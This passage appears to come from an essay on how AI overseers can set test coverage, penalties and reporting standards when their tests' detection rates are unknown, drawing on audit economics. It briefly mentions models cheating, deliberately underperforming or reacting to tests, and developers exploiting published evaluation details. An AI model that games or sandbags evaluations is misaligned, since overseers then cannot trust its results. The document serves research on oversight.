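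The same approach works for deterrence. Testing half of all models with a penalty of 10 is just enough if d is 0.6, but far too little if d is 0.2. To deter in both cases while still testing half of all models, the overseer would need a penalty of at least 30. If it tested every model, 15 would be enough. Planning for the weaker test may lead to unnecessary testing or an unnecessarily high penalty, but that is usually better than deterring nobody.

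Even a penalty that large won't deter a developer that believes its unsafe model is safe, so the overseer still has reason to want a better test.

Economists have studied parts of this problem, but mostly in cases where somebody knows the detection rate. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), an audit reveals the truth with a known probability and otherwise repeats what the person being audited said. The less reliable the audit, the less influence each person's claims should have on the decision. For AI, this suggests that an overseer with a weak test should give less weight to what developers say about their own models.

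*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) treats detection and punishment as separate tools and concludes that audit intensity "should be tuned rather than maximized". It also considers how to learn a good audit policy from incomplete feedback. An AI overseer's feedback is also incomplete, because it learns of the breaches its tests catch but not the ones they miss.

*Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) drops the assumption that the overseer knows how common each type of person or company is, and looks for rules that do as well as possible in the worst case. It finds that several rules can do equally well in the worst case but differ in other cases, so this standard alone doesn't identify the most useful one. An overseer that has covered the worst case should therefore still ask which of its options would work best if the test turned out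 to be good.

*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that repeatedly gives a resource to whoever claims to need it most, and can audit the winner afterwards. The planner starts with no knowledge of how much the claimants usually need the resource, but it can get close to the best possible result with few audits. The number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 1,000 rounds to a million would roughly double it. The method also works with some kinds of noisy or manipulated audits, and it lets participants object when the planner's estimates about them are wrong. But it relies on many rounds with the same participants, and an AI overseer may see only a few new models from each developer before the technology changes.

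None of this theory shows what an overseer should do if it doesn't know d, can't see its misses and faces a model that may react to the test. For now, the most practical step is to make evaluators report their methods along with their findings. OpenAI recommends reporting the claim being tested, the exact system, the harness, the budget, the efforts made to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks for problems such as cheating and deliberate underperformance. Ghanem and Al-Bander would add a statement of whether each observation was complete and what it left out. They point out that a genuine record can still be incomplete, for example if the recording software cut a long session short.

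If the evaluator publishes every detail, a developer could learn which risks it can safely neglect, as in Burnat and Davidson's model. The evaluator could instead give the most revealing details only to the overseer.

OpenAI's list doesn't include how often the same method finds planted breaches, which is the number that would help the overseer most. With it, an evaluator could report that it found no breach, that its method had exposed 12 of 20 planted ones, and that the model's scores were still rising when the budget ran out. An overseer could then roughly estimate the remaining risk, and would know to treat the estimate as optimistic.
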